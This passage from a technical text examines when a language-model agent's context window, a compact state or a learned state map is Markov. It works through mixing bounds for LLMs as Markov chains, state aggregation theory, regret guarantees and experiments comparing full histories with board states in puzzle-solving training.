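The odds of what happens next differ even though the context and the action are the same, so the context window isn't Markov. The latest observation wasn't Markov at the fork in the corridor for the same reason.

The full logs of the two runs differ because only log B contains the second edit. A complete log is Markov by construction, even though it doesn't show everything on the disk.

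Averaging over such runs doesn't make the window a Markov state, because the average depends on how often the agent keeps its edit, just as the recovery rates in the incomplete medical record depended on whom the doctor treated. Training changes the agent's behavior, so it would also change the environment's apparent transition probabilities.

The agent can recover the lost information by opening the settings file, which takes one extra step. A better summary, such as "the time limit is now 60", would have made that step unnecessary. Other information, such as a password that a website displayed only once, cannot be recovered.

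The disk's contents alone aren't a Markov state for the whole system. Two agents with identical disks but different contexts may run different commands, and their disks will then differ too. Predicting how the agent and its environment will behave together also requires the context window, the relevant parts of the outside world and any data the harness stores outside the context, such as the number of steps since the last summary.

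### Checking whether the window is Markov

One way to test whether the window is Markov for a given task and harness is to train two predictors of the next observation. The first receives the window and the action, and the second also receives the deleted parts of the log. If the second does better on new runs, the window isn't Markov.

The test by Shi and colleagues requires the agent to choose its actions using only the proposed state. This condition caused trouble earlier, but these data meet it because the model receives nothing but its window. A failure can still go undetected. If the agent always reads the settings file before it runs the test, the data will never include the comparison that would reveal the failure. A weak predictor might also miss the relevant line in a long log.

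A more direct check is to take two copies of the workspace with different pasts, give the agent the same context in both, and run the same command. If the results consistently differ, and randomness in the command doesn't explain it, that is evidence against treating the context window as the state. If the results agree, that supports that choice only for that command and those two pasts.

### A language model as a finite Markov chain

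For a model without tools, we can sometimes identify the state from the design of the software. Suppose the model only writes text, and the harness drops the oldest token whenever the window is full. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the whole window, rather than the latest token alone, is then a Markov state, because the model bases its next token only on the window.

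Even then, the rest of the software must not keep information from before the window. The *sampler* picks each token using the model's probabilities, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) notes that some samplers, such as Mirostat, have an internal state that depends on the history. Stored calculations from tokens that have left the window could also carry extra information.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, study such a model as a *Markov chain*, a process with the Markov property but no choices to make. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the window holds K of them, the number of states is

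T + T² + … + Tᴷ = T(Tᴷ − 1)/(T − 1)

For a large vocabulary, the number of states is only slightly more than Tᴷ. Each state has just T possible successors, one for each next token. A text shorter than K tokens grows until the window is full, and the chain never returns to a shorter text.

Zekri and colleagues assume that the model gives every token a positive probability. Any full window can then follow any other after K steps, because the model only has to write out its tokens. They prove that the chain has a unique *stationary distribution*, in which each window j has a long-run share of the time, πⱼ, that doesn't depend on the prompt. If Pₙ(i, j) is the probability of being in window j after n steps from text i, then for all n of at least K,

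|Pₙ(i, j) − πⱼ| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The constant ε is the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, of getting from one to the other in exactly K steps.

### A case with 14 states

Zekri and colleagues tested this on a vocabulary of two digits and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states and 28 possible transitions. The next digit is 0 if the last three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. They trained a small network on a sequence of 40 digits, gave it each of the 14 states as input and read off every transition probability.

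They then varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it increases. The chain reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1. At 0.2, it still hadn't reached it after a million steps.

The rule itself explains why low temperatures are slow. A process that follows it exactly stays forever in one of four loops:

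- 000
- 111
- 010, 101
- 001, 011, 110, 100

A sequence that follows the rule therefore contains at most four different windows, however long it is. This fits the finding by Zekri and colleagues that the trained network's stationary distribution was concentrated on the windows from its training data. The network can leave a loop only by departing from the rule, which it rarely does at a low temperature.

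Suppose it breaks the rule 10% of the time in every window. The least likely path between two full windows requires breaking the rule three times in a row, so ε = 0.1³ = 0.001. The bound falls below 0.01 after about 6,900 steps. With eight full windows, we can also calculate the true difference directly. It falls below 0.01 after 39 steps, so the bound is loose.

### Why the bound says nothing about a real model

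From any full window, the chain must be in one of the Tᴷ full windows K steps later. Zekri and colleagues prove that all of these recur, so each has a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The smallest can't exceed the average, so

ε ≤ 1/Tᴷ

To bring the bound down to 0.01, n/K has to be about 2.3/ε, because (1 − 2ε)ᵐ is roughly e^(−2εm). The number of steps is therefore at least about

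2.3 · K · Tᴷ

The best case is a model that picks every token uniformly at random, so ε is exactly 1/Tᴷ. After K steps, the window no longer depends on the prompt at all, because the model has replaced every token in it. The bound still requires about 2.3 · K · Tᴷ steps.

GPT-3, released in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, so Tᴷ is about 10⁹⁶²⁸. The bound reaches 0.01 only after more than 10⁹⁶³¹ steps. Zekri and colleagues compare the model's 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens with about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, so training can have included at most about one transition in 10⁹⁶²⁰. The more recent MiniMax-M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens and a window of 192,000, which allows more than 10^1,000,000 different windows.

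Even a bound of 0.01 would be almost uninformative about GPT-3, because it applies to one window at a time and the average share πⱼ is 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸.

Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for their toy model and for three larger language models, with ε set to 10⁻⁶. An ε that large is possible only if a model has at most a million full windows, which limits the window to 19 tokens with a two-token vocabulary and to one token with GPT-3's vocabulary. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound for a window of 2,048 tokens would fall to 0.01 after about five billion steps. The plot shows how the bound changes with K, but not how quickly a prompt's influence fades in a real model.

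Reaching the stationary distribution doesn't imply that a model will start repeating itself in a loop, although Zekri and colleagues also suggest that it should. A chain in its stationary distribution keeps moving among all its windows, and if every token is equally likely, the text is random. In the toy case, the loops are strongest at low temperatures, where the chain is furthest from reaching its stationary distribution.

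Whether windows recur also depends on how one treats the end of an answer. In the MDP used by Han and Hu, the end token leads to a final state, and they assume that every answer ends, so the process eventually stays in that state and no earlier state recurs. In the chain used by Zekri and colleagues, the model generates text forever. Both reasonably describe the same network, but only the second has a stationary distribution worth studying.

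### Conditions that need repeated visits

One successful trial proves that a state can be reached from another, but no number of failed trials proves that it can't. Showing by trial that the full windows are **communicating**, meaning that each can be reached from every other, would require visiting all 10⁹⁶²⁸ of them.

For a model without tools, the diameter is much easier to prove than to test. Suppose the harness drops the oldest token when the window of K tokens is full, and we leave out shorter texts. The tokens are the agent's actions, so it can reach any window by writing it, which takes at most K steps. The diameter is therefore K, or 2,048 for GPT-3. The regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues is still too large to be useful, because it is also proportional to the number of states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the total reward available until the agent has taken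 more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

An agent can return to the same text without returning to the same situation. If it deletes the only copy of a file, it can write the same words as before, but the file won't come back. An agent with tools also can't produce every context window by itself, because part of the text comes from the tools.

A process *mixes* when its starting point stops affecting the probabilities of what it does later. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the standard result for models with a short fixed memory. If every context can be reached from every other and the process is not periodic, the frequencies of contexts in a single run converge to the stationary distribution as the run gets longer. One run is therefore enough to measure them in principle, but in GPT-3 a context window of average frequency recurs only once in 10⁹⁶²⁸ steps, so no one can measure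 its frequency.

A tester can instead compare a feature of the text, such as its language. Suppose a model starts from an English prompt in one set of runs and a French prompt in another. If 90% of the first set and 10% of the second are in English after 10,000 tokens, the model hasn't mixed. If both figures are 50%, it may have mixed, or the two sets may still differ in some other way.

Some worst-case guarantees require a limit on the agent's errors after *every* history. Pakniyat, for example, bounds the probability that a model makes a series of claims without error, using assumptions about the chance of an error given the history so far. If that chance were at most 1% after every history, a model would make 100 claims in a row without error at least about 37% of the time.

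Testing a model on randomly chosen prompts estimates its average error rate. If the model answers 3,000 such prompts without a mistake, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. But it may still fail every time on some rare prompt that wasn't in the sample. For the same reason, this kind of testing can't show that an agent's worst-case regret is low.

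### What greedy decoding changes

With *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most likely token. If the model also has no tools, each window has exactly one successor. There are finitely many windows, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the text repeats in a cycle. Pakniyat proves this for any model with a limited window.

Greedy decoding makes transitions easier to check, because each window has only one possible successor and a single visit shows what it is. But the chain is no longer communicating unless one cycle includes every full window, since some full windows can't be reached from others. In the 14-state case, greedy decoding with the exact rule produces the four separate loops, and the starting digits determine which one the text ends up in. Setting ε = 0 also makes the bound equal to 1, which is uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most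 1.

The proof allows up to Tᴷ steps before a repetition, but cycles can appear much sooner. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 50 rounds. The sentence is a Markov state here because nothing else carries over from one round to the next. With greedy decoding, the models were typically repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences after a few rounds. With random sampling, they took longer to repeat a sentence and produced many more different ones.

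The result of Zekri and colleagues requires every token to remain possible, but many samplers discard unlikely tokens. One common type keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to make up, say, 95% of the probability. If a model is repeating a phrase and gives the next token of it a probability of 96%, the sampler discards all the others, so that token is certain to be chosen. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* calls such a state locked. If the state is locked at every token of the phrase on each repetition, the model can never leave the loop, even though it gives other tokens some probability.

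Greedy decoding removes randomness only from the model. An agent that sends the same query to a search engine on different days may get different results.

### What sampling can still estimate

A text is much easier to restore than a situation in the world, because a developer can save an unfinished answer and let the model continue it as often as needed. In the corridor, an agent can't return to an earlier history without resets.

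In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the value of unfinished answers, or token prefixes. They collected about 5,000 prefixes from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model finish each one 20 times. The average score of the 20 endings is the estimate of the prefix's value. If the true chance of success is one half, the estimate is off by about 0.09 on average, and more endings would reduce the error.

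They compared these values with the predictions of a *critic*, a second network that standard training methods use to estimate the value of each prefix. On unfinished answers that it hadn't seen in training, the critic had an average error of 0.161. Using the model's average score on the whole problem as the estimate gave an error of 0.164. The critic's predictions had become nearly the same as that average. So sampling can measure the value of one prefix quite well, but a network trained on many prefixes may fail to learn how their values differ.

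Sampling can also estimate averages over a known set of prompts, such as how often a model answers correctly before any training with rewards. Zekri and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for learning. It requires a number of tokens roughly proportional to T, while counting transitions would require a number that grows with Tᴷ. Their guarantee requires fewer tokens because it limits the average error on typical text rather than the error in every window. It also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly. Their calculated errors of about 0.7% to 2.2% for real models leave out the factor for how strongly tokens depend on one another, which they couldn't measure.

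Their experiments suggest that learning with so little data works only when different states have something in common. They gave language models a sequence from a Markov chain and compared the models' predictions with those from simple counting. With 700 states that represented the position of a randomly drifting particle, the model they tested did better than counting. The particle usually moves a short distance, so its behavior in one position helps predict its behavior in nearby positions. When the transition probabilities were themselves random, models had difficulty with more than nine states.

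A developer with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the exact chance of any particular text by multiplying them instead of sampling, even if the text is too rare to turn up in a test. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* uses this method to calculate how likely a model is to stay in a given loop. The result holds for one version of the software, because two programs that run the same model can give slightly different probabilities, as Han and Hu note.

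These methods measure what the model will write, not what its tools will return. The chance that a test passes when the agent runs it also depends on the workspace, so a saved text isn't enough to estimate that chance.

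## Smaller states that make the assumption informative again

If a state map Φ maps different histories to the same state, states can repeat and the Markov assumption can be false. A harness that compacts a language-model agent's context applies such a map, because different logs can produce the same summary.

### When a state map produces an MDP

Suppose an agent takes action a after history h. The probability that it then reaches state s′ with reward r is

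P_Φ(s′, r | h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a)

The sum runs over the observations o that bring reward r and for which Φ(h, a, o) = s′. The states form an MDP if, for every action, next state and reward,

P_Φ(s′, r | h, a) = P_Φ(s′, r | h̃, a) whenever Φ(h) = Φ(h̃)

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* proves that solving this MDP also solves the original environment. The best action and its value are the same in state Φ(h) as after the history h.

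The full-history map always meets this condition. A map that sends every history to a single state makes the next state perfectly predictable, so only the rewards can break the condition. In an environment without rewards, both maps meet the condition and we learn nothing from either. We learn something when a map with few states meets the condition and also predicts the rewards.

In the repeated corridor, the map to position and signal has 24 states and passes the Markov test. Dropping the signal leaves 12 positions, and the map then fails at the fork. So merging Markov states can destroy the Markov property. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a deterministic environment with four states. After two of the states are merged, one action leads from the merged state to state A half the time if the agent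 has been acting at random. But if the agent has just come from A, the same action always leads back there. The agent can also stay in the merged state for any number of steps, so no fixed amount of memory is enough to predict where it will go next.

### Hutter's price for a state map

Hutter proposed a way to choose a more useful map than the full history. Each map gets a cost, which is the number of bits needed to write down a recorded history in terms of its states:

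Cost(Φ) = bits for the states, given the actions + bits for the rewards, given the states and actions + bits for Φ itself

Predictable sequences take fewer bits to encode. A sequence of n independent symbols of m kinds takes about nH + ½(m − 1) log₂ n bits, where H is the average uncertainty per symbol and the second term is the number of bits needed to describe how frequent each symbol is. Too many states increase the total because there are more frequencies to describe, and too few increase it because the rewards are harder to predict.

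In Hutter's example, an agent watches fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and each reward is twice the previous toss plus the latest one. The map keeps the last k tosses. For 1,000 steps, Hutter's formulas give these costs in bits, leaving out the cost of Φ itself:

| Tosses kept | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
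| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The map with the lowest cost keeps two tosses, which is the right number. But keeping one toss has a higher cost than keeping none, so a search that adds one toss at a time and stops when the cost rises would never reach two.

The criterion does worse in the repeated corridor. For an agent that turns at random, the long-run costs in bits per walk are:

| State | States | Rewards | Total |
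|---|---|---|---|
| One state for everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position and signal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last twelve observations | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The cost correctly penalizes the window of twelve observations, which uses ten bits per walk to encode the lamps. But the other three maps tie, and the single state wins the tie because it has the fewest frequencies to describe. An agent with that state can earn at most ½ per walk on average.

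The tie arises because recording the signal takes one bit and saves exactly one bit in predicting the reward. In Hutter's example, each toss affects two rewards, so recording it saves more bits than it takes. If each walk had two forks and the same signal applied to both, a state containing position and signal would need one bit less per walk than a state without the signal.

Hutter suspected that the criterion penalizes large state sets too heavily and proposed a second version, which codes only the rewards. This version produces the same tie in the corridor because it leaves out the observations, and the reward for a random turn is unpredictable without the signal. Counting each bit of reward twice would favor position and signal. Hutter left open whether the second version is the right criterion.

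### Windows and beliefs

The simplest state is the last k observations, like the stacked Atari frames. Using it means assuming that nothing older matters. The repeated corridor needs a window of twelve observations, which produces 24,576 states, and adding one more lamp would make the assumption false.

Hutter also considers windows that reach further back only after certain recent observations. These don't help much at the fork, where the window has to include all ten lamps to reach the signal and so still needs 2,048 states.

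Another option is the belief state, the probabilities of the hidden states given the history. If b(s) is the present probability of hidden state s, then after action a and observation o the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s′, o | s, a) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over s, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent needs only its old belief, its action and the new observation to compute its new belief, so it can throw the history away.

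Suppose we remove the signal from the corridor and make the lamps' colors depend on the correct turn instead. Each lamp shines red with probability 0.6 if left is correct and 0.4 if right is. After seven red lamps and three green ones, the odds for left are 1.5⁴ to 1, a probability of about 84%. The order of the colors doesn't matter, so the agent can have only 11 different beliefs at the fork, from 1,024 possible histories.

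This approach assumes that the agent has the right list of hidden states and the right probabilities. If only the tenth lamp gave a clue, the correct probability would be 60% or 40%, depending on its color, and the agent couldn't tell which from its count of red lamps. Even with a correct model, there may be infinitely many possible beliefs, so an agent may never have the same one twice. Hutter suggests rounding beliefs to a finite set of values, but the rounded beliefs may be only approximately Markov.

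### Merging histories with the same future

The physicist James Crutchfield and the statistician Cosma Shalizi helped develop *causal states*, which group histories without requiring a list of hidden states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In an environment with actions, these probabilities must match for every sequence of actions the agent might take.

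Causal states are always Markov. Suppose h and h̃ share a causal state, and the agent takes action a and sees o after both. The probability of o is the same after both histories, and so is the probability of o followed by any particular future. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of that future once o has occurred, so that probability is also the same for both. The two longer histories therefore share a causal state. A map with fewer states would have to merge two histories whose futures have different probabilities, so it could not predict every future correctly.

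The repeated corridor has 24 causal states if rewards count as observations and 12 if they don't, because without rewards the signal affects nothing that the agent will see. Causal states also keep information that is useless for earning rewards. If the tenth lamp always had the same color as the first, the agent would have to remember that color for most of the walk, and there would be 42 causal states.

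The assumption that there are only a few causal states can be false. When an agent tosses a coin of unknown bias, each count of heads and tails so far leads to a different prediction, so the number of causal states is infinite. An agent also cannot confirm from limited data that two histories have exactly the same future.

An *approximate information state* only has to predict nearly as well as the full history. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, study a version that they consider essentially the same. The agent computes each new state from its last state, its action and the new observation. They assume that for every history, the state and the full history give probabilities that differ by at most ε for any event concerning the next observation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values calculated from the state then differ from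 the best values based on the full history by at most

ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 1. An ε of 0.1 guarantees only an error of at most 10, which is uninformative because no total reward can exceed 10. In the corridor with only position as the state, ε is ½, because a left turn is rewarded with probability ½ given the position but with probability 0 or 1 given the history. Testing can show that ε is too small by finding a single history that violates it, but no number of tests can establish that ε is large enough for every history.

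### Finite automata over histories

A *regular decision process* is an environment in which the history matters only through the state of a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each action and observation. The repeated corridor is an example, with 24 states. The assumption fails if the agent has to count without limit. For example, no finite automaton can always tell whether an endless row of lamps has so far shown more red than green.

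An agent may be unable to tell from its data which automaton is correct. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) compares two models of a small T-maze with the actions "wait" and "run". Waiting shows "left" or "right" at random in both models. In the first model, running after a wait shows the same observation again, while in the second it shows a new random one. An agent that always waits visits both memory states of the first model, but both models give the same probability to everything it sees, so waiting longer never changes the odds between them. An agent that waits and sees "left", then runs and sees "right", can rule out the first model.

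An agent that always obeys the signal in the corridor has the same problem.

Murjani and Patel's algorithm runs both automata side by side and searches the pairs of states that the agent's behavior can reach. If some reachable pair gives different odds for an action the agent sometimes takes, the algorithm returns the shortest experiment that would separate the models. Otherwise, it proves that no amount of data from that behavior can separate them. The running time is proportional to the number of state pairs. The algorithm assumes that the set of actions the agent might take is the same after every history, so it would have to be extended to handle the obedient agent. Its results matched exhaustive checks on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

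They also used it to check an assumption behind an earlier learning guarantee for regular decision processes. The assumption is that the agent's behavior reveals differences between states. It failed in three of their four test environments and held trivially in the fourth, where the agent could reach only one state at each step. Adding the experiment that the algorithm recommended made the assumption true in the three environments where it had failed.

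Finding such experiments by chance gets harder as they get longer. In a test corridor with a separating experiment eight steps long, five runs of that experiment typically changed the odds between the models by a factor of about 1,000, compared with about 1.15 for five runs of random actions. The algorithm needs two specific models to compare. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether data can identify the right model within a whole class.

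### Merging histories with the same values

A state can be good enough for choosing actions without being Markov. Let Q*(h, a) be the best expected discounted reward after taking action a in history h, with rewards between 0 and 1. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, also by Hutter, assumes only that

|Q*(h, a) − Q*(h̃, a)| ≤ ε whenever Φ(h) = Φ(h̃)

for every action. A planner can then build a substitute MDP by averaging the transition probabilities of the histories in each state, with any weights. The best policy for the substitute loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in the original environment, after any history.

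In the repeated corridor with ε = 0, this allows a map with only 13 states. The value of moving forward before the fork depends on the position but not the signal, so one state is enough for each of the eleven positions there. The fork needs two states, one for each signal. The map isn't Markov, because position 10 leads to one fork state after some histories and to the other after the rest. But both fork states have the same best value, so the resulting policy is optimal despite the averaging.

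The agent still has to remember the signal. The state at position 10 doesn't include it, so the agent must look it up in its history to determine which fork state comes next. The theorem makes the planning problem smaller but doesn't reduce the memory the agent needs.

Merging histories that have the same best action can still lead a learner to choose a worse one. Hutter gives an example with two situations and an agent that counts only the next reward. Action α earns 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while β earns 0 and ½, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first situation, and β leads to either with equal probability. If a learner merges the two situations, it finds that α earns 1/6 on average and β earns ¼, so it chooses β.

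By rounding the values of Q* to a grid, Hutter proves that every environment has a map that loses at most ε′ and has no more than

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^A

states, where A is the number of actions. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10, the bound is 9 million states. It is the same for any number of observations or hidden states. With ten actions it rises to about 6 × 10³⁴. Majeed studies a remedy that splits each action into a series of choices between two options.

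This is an existence theorem, and constructing the map requires Q*. Someone who had Q* could already choose the best action and wouldn't need the map. Hutter acknowledges this but argues that the theorem still helps someone searching a large collection of maps, because they need not reject a map for failing to be Markov.

### Regret for an agent with limited memory

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) prove a guarantee for an agent that cannot store its history. The designer provides a finite set of S states and a rule that computes the next state from the current state, the action and the new observation. The agent then uses a form of Q-learning that starts with optimistic estimates and plans further ahead as it gains experience. The environment may depend on the whole history in any way.

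Two quantities measure the difficulty. The *averaging time* of a policy is the smallest τ such that, from any history, its expected average reward over T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. The *distortion* Δ is the largest difference between the best values of the same action after two histories with the same state, for any planning horizon of τ or longer. Compared with any policy whose averaging time is at most τ, the agent's regret after T steps is at most about

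(√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SA · T^(1/5) + τ⁵ + Δ · T

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the size of the environment doesn't appear in it. The first three terms become negligible per step as T grows, but Δ · T doesn't, so it represents the lasting loss from an imperfect state. Dong and colleagues prove that, if the best policy based on the states has a finite averaging time, the agent's long-run loss per step is at most four times the distortion for that averaging time. In some environments, no policy based on the states can lose less than the distortion itself.

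In the repeated corridor, the best policy has an averaging time of 11/12. With position and signal as the state, the distortion is 0, so the agent eventually learns to act optimally. But even without the omitted factors, it takes about 19 billion steps for the bound to fall below the regret of an agent that earns nothing.

With position alone as the state, the distortion is 1, because a left turn at the fork is worth 1 more after a left signal. The bound is four times the distortion, so it allows a long-run loss of 4 per step, although no agent in the corridor can lose more than 1/12 per step. The bound is informative there only if the distortion is below 1/48.

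In the journal version, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) add that the bound can be infinite if the averaging time is infinite, since the agent may then be unable to undo its mistakes. The guarantee therefore formally covers any environment but can be vacuous for one with traps.

In a simulation of a service station, the agent does well with a very small state. It observes only arrivals and departures, and its state records whether a customer is present. But the arrival rate depends on the past, much as in Van Roy's example of a queue. In this case, it depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. Fast service costs more but brings in more customers later. Over 200 simulations, the agent did better than a policy of always giving slow service. Two simpler agents, one of which tried small changes to its policy and measured their effect, never switched to fast service.

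Chandak and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning also converges when the states aren't Markov, if the agent follows a fixed policy based on its state and keeps trying every action in every state, and if the process has stable long-run statistics. Q-learning then converges to the correct values for an averaged environment. In the corridor with the latest observation as the state, it would learn that both turns at the fork are equally good, which is true only on average.

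### Why good maps are hard to find

An agent can't tell that a map is bad by solving the resulting MDP, because the Bellman equation for the merged states has an exact solution even when there is only one state. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* suggests comparing each map with a finer one. If splitting a state changes the best values or actions, the coarser map has discarded important information.

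Splitting the histories at the fork by signal reveals such a change, but splitting them by the color of any lamp doesn't. There are 2²⁰⁴⁷ ways to divide the 2,048 histories of a first walk into at most two groups, too many to try, so the search depends on someone proposing useful splits. Lengthening a window gradually brings no gain until it reaches the signal. Hutter considers inventing good candidate maps the most challenging part of the search.

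A neural network can learn from data how to map histories to states, but its training goal may reward the wrong map. Allen and colleagues point out that a network trained only to predict its own next state can succeed by giving every history the same state. Training it to reproduce the whole observation prevents this but also makes it keep irrelevant detail. Their method instead trains the network to identify the action taken between two successive states and to tell real pairs of successive states from false ones. In a small grid world shown as images, the learned states worked as well as the true coordinates. The method assumes that each observation identifies the underlying state, which isn't true at the fork.

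Chandak and colleagues train a network to predict the next observation from a state that it updates at every step. This can work with hidden state, but in the corridor the signal doesn't improve any prediction until the reward arrives, eleven steps after the signal last appears. If the network isn't trained to predict the reward, keeping the signal never improves its predictions.

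## Experiments with full histories and compact states in language-model training

Developers who train language models with rewards usually treat all the text so far as the state. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) argue that this choice limits what the models can learn. They compared the full history with a compact state on tasks where a suitable compact state is known.

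### A lock with ten positions

The first task is a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. Yuan and Xie trained two small networks with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table. The network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. The one that received the list of previous actions still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

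If each attempt lasted ten steps, a table could have held values for all 1,023 lists of nine or fewer actions, so the number of histories alone wouldn't explain the failure. The network also had trouble learning which lists lead to the same position.

### Three puzzles

Yuan and Xie then trained language models on Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a number grid that has "greater than" signs between cells). The current board is a Markov state in all three.

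They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each combination of puzzle and input type. They trained each copy first on 4,000 examples and then with GRPO, a method that makes the moves from better-than-average attempts more likely. The model attempted each puzzle eight times, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if it solved the puzzle and 0 otherwise.

During training, the puzzle software updated the board after each move. In the tests, a second language model predicted the next board instead. Yuan and Xie had trained it on 91,000 to 174,000 examples per puzzle. They gave each player 100 new puzzles and 128 attempts at each. They also tried harder puzzles than any in training, such as Sudokus with ten blanks instead of six and Sokoban boards that need at least 12 to 14 steps instead of 6 to 10. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

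| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki | Harder Sudoku | Harder Sokoban | Harder Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All boards and all moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 | 71.2 | 30.2 | 16.9 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |

Yuan and Xie's main comparison is between the first and last rows. The scores for the first row are slightly different in their summary table (92.3, 2.5 and 0.2).

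GRPO training also widened the range of puzzles the model could solve when it saw the current board. The share of Futoshiki puzzles it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 11% to 85%. When it saw only the first board and the moves, the share rose from 5% to 7%.

### What the scores measure

All three inputs are Markov states. The puzzles are deterministic, so the first board and the moves determine every later board. The Markov property therefore can't explain why the scores differ.

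The middle row is the full history in the usual sense, a record of both observations and actions. On Sokoban, adding the boards to the moves raised the score from 2.3 to 57.4, and keeping only the current board raised it to 76.1. Most of the gap between 2.3 and 76.1 therefore comes from having to work out the current board, and a smaller part comes from carrying a record that the model no longer needs. On the harder Sokoban boards, the full history did almost as well as the current board alone.

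Working out the board was especially difficult because Yuan and Xie required the models to output a move without writing any reasoning first. When they allowed reasoning, the models predicted future boards in their text and solved the puzzle as a whole. Letting the models reason first would have defeated the purpose of the experiment, but people normally use such models that way.

Sokoban moves are directions, so a player who sees only the moves has to simulate the whole game. A Futoshiki move names a cell and a number, which makes the board much easier to reconstruct. When Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B on a larger set of examples without GRPO, the version that saw the first board and the moves solved 57.9% of Futoshiki attempts, compared with 62.5% for the version that saw the current board. The figures for Sokoban were 2.2% and 56.2%. So the score of 0.1 on Futoshiki reflects a failure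 to learn from rare rewards, since the same model could play fairly well from the same input.

GRPO learns nothing about correct moves from a puzzle if all eight attempts fail. After the first examples, the model given the current board solved about 0.1% of Futoshiki attempts, or roughly one per training step, and the model given only the moves solved fewer than half as many. Such a small difference might decide whether learning starts. But a difference in starting success can't explain the Sokoban results, where a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, went from 0.5% to 1.0% with the moves and from 0.2% to 89.7% with the current board.

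Yuan and Xie also replaced the rare reward with the true *advantage* of each move, which measures how much worse it is than the best available move. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, this is 0 if the puzzle can still be solved and −1 otherwise. The gap on Futoshiki then shrank from about 75 points to 10, as the model scored 54.8 with the moves and 64.8 with the current board. On Sudoku, the smaller model still scored 83.4 with the current board and only 28.9 with the moves. These results support Yuan and Xie's claim that a compact state helps a model generalize, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model and puzzle.

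### The theorem and its assumptions

Yuan and Xie also prove an upper limit on how far a learner falls short of the best policy. They assume deterministic transitions, H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For a learner that uses the action history, the shortfall of its best policy during training is at most

H · ε_opt + H · √C · ε_stat

The first error, ε_opt, measures how far the updates are from making full use of the estimated advantages. The second, ε_stat, limits the typical error in those estimates on the learner's own runs. C measures how rarely the learner does what the best policy would do:

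C = max E[(d*(x, a) / d(x, a))²]

Here d*(x, a) is the probability that the best policy is in state x and takes action a at a given step, and d(x, a) is the same probability for the learner. The average is over the learner's behavior, and the maximum is over all steps and rounds of training.

For a learner that uses the compact state, C counts states instead of histories, and the limit has an extra term, 2H³ · ε_P. For every state and action, the probability that the transition model predicts the wrong next state is at most ε_P.

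Suppose a learner always fills six Sudoku blanks correctly but in random order, while the best policy uses one fixed order. There are 720 possible orders, so C is 720 when the state is the full history. It is 60 when the state is the current board, because different orders can lead to the same partly filled board. With ten blanks, C is about 3.6 million for histories and 1,260 for boards.

Yuan and Xie illustrate the theorem with the combination lock, but the two values of C are equal in that example. An agent can be at the tenth position on the tenth step only if its first nine actions were all correct, so just one history leads there. For an agent that acts at random, both values are 1,024. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two networks.

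The theorem also doesn't explain why adding the boards to the moves helped so much on Sokoban. The boards follow from the moves, so C is the same with or without them. More generally, the theorem compares two upper limits on the shortfall, assuming that ε_opt and ε_stat are each the same for both learners. A smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the shortfall itself is smaller.

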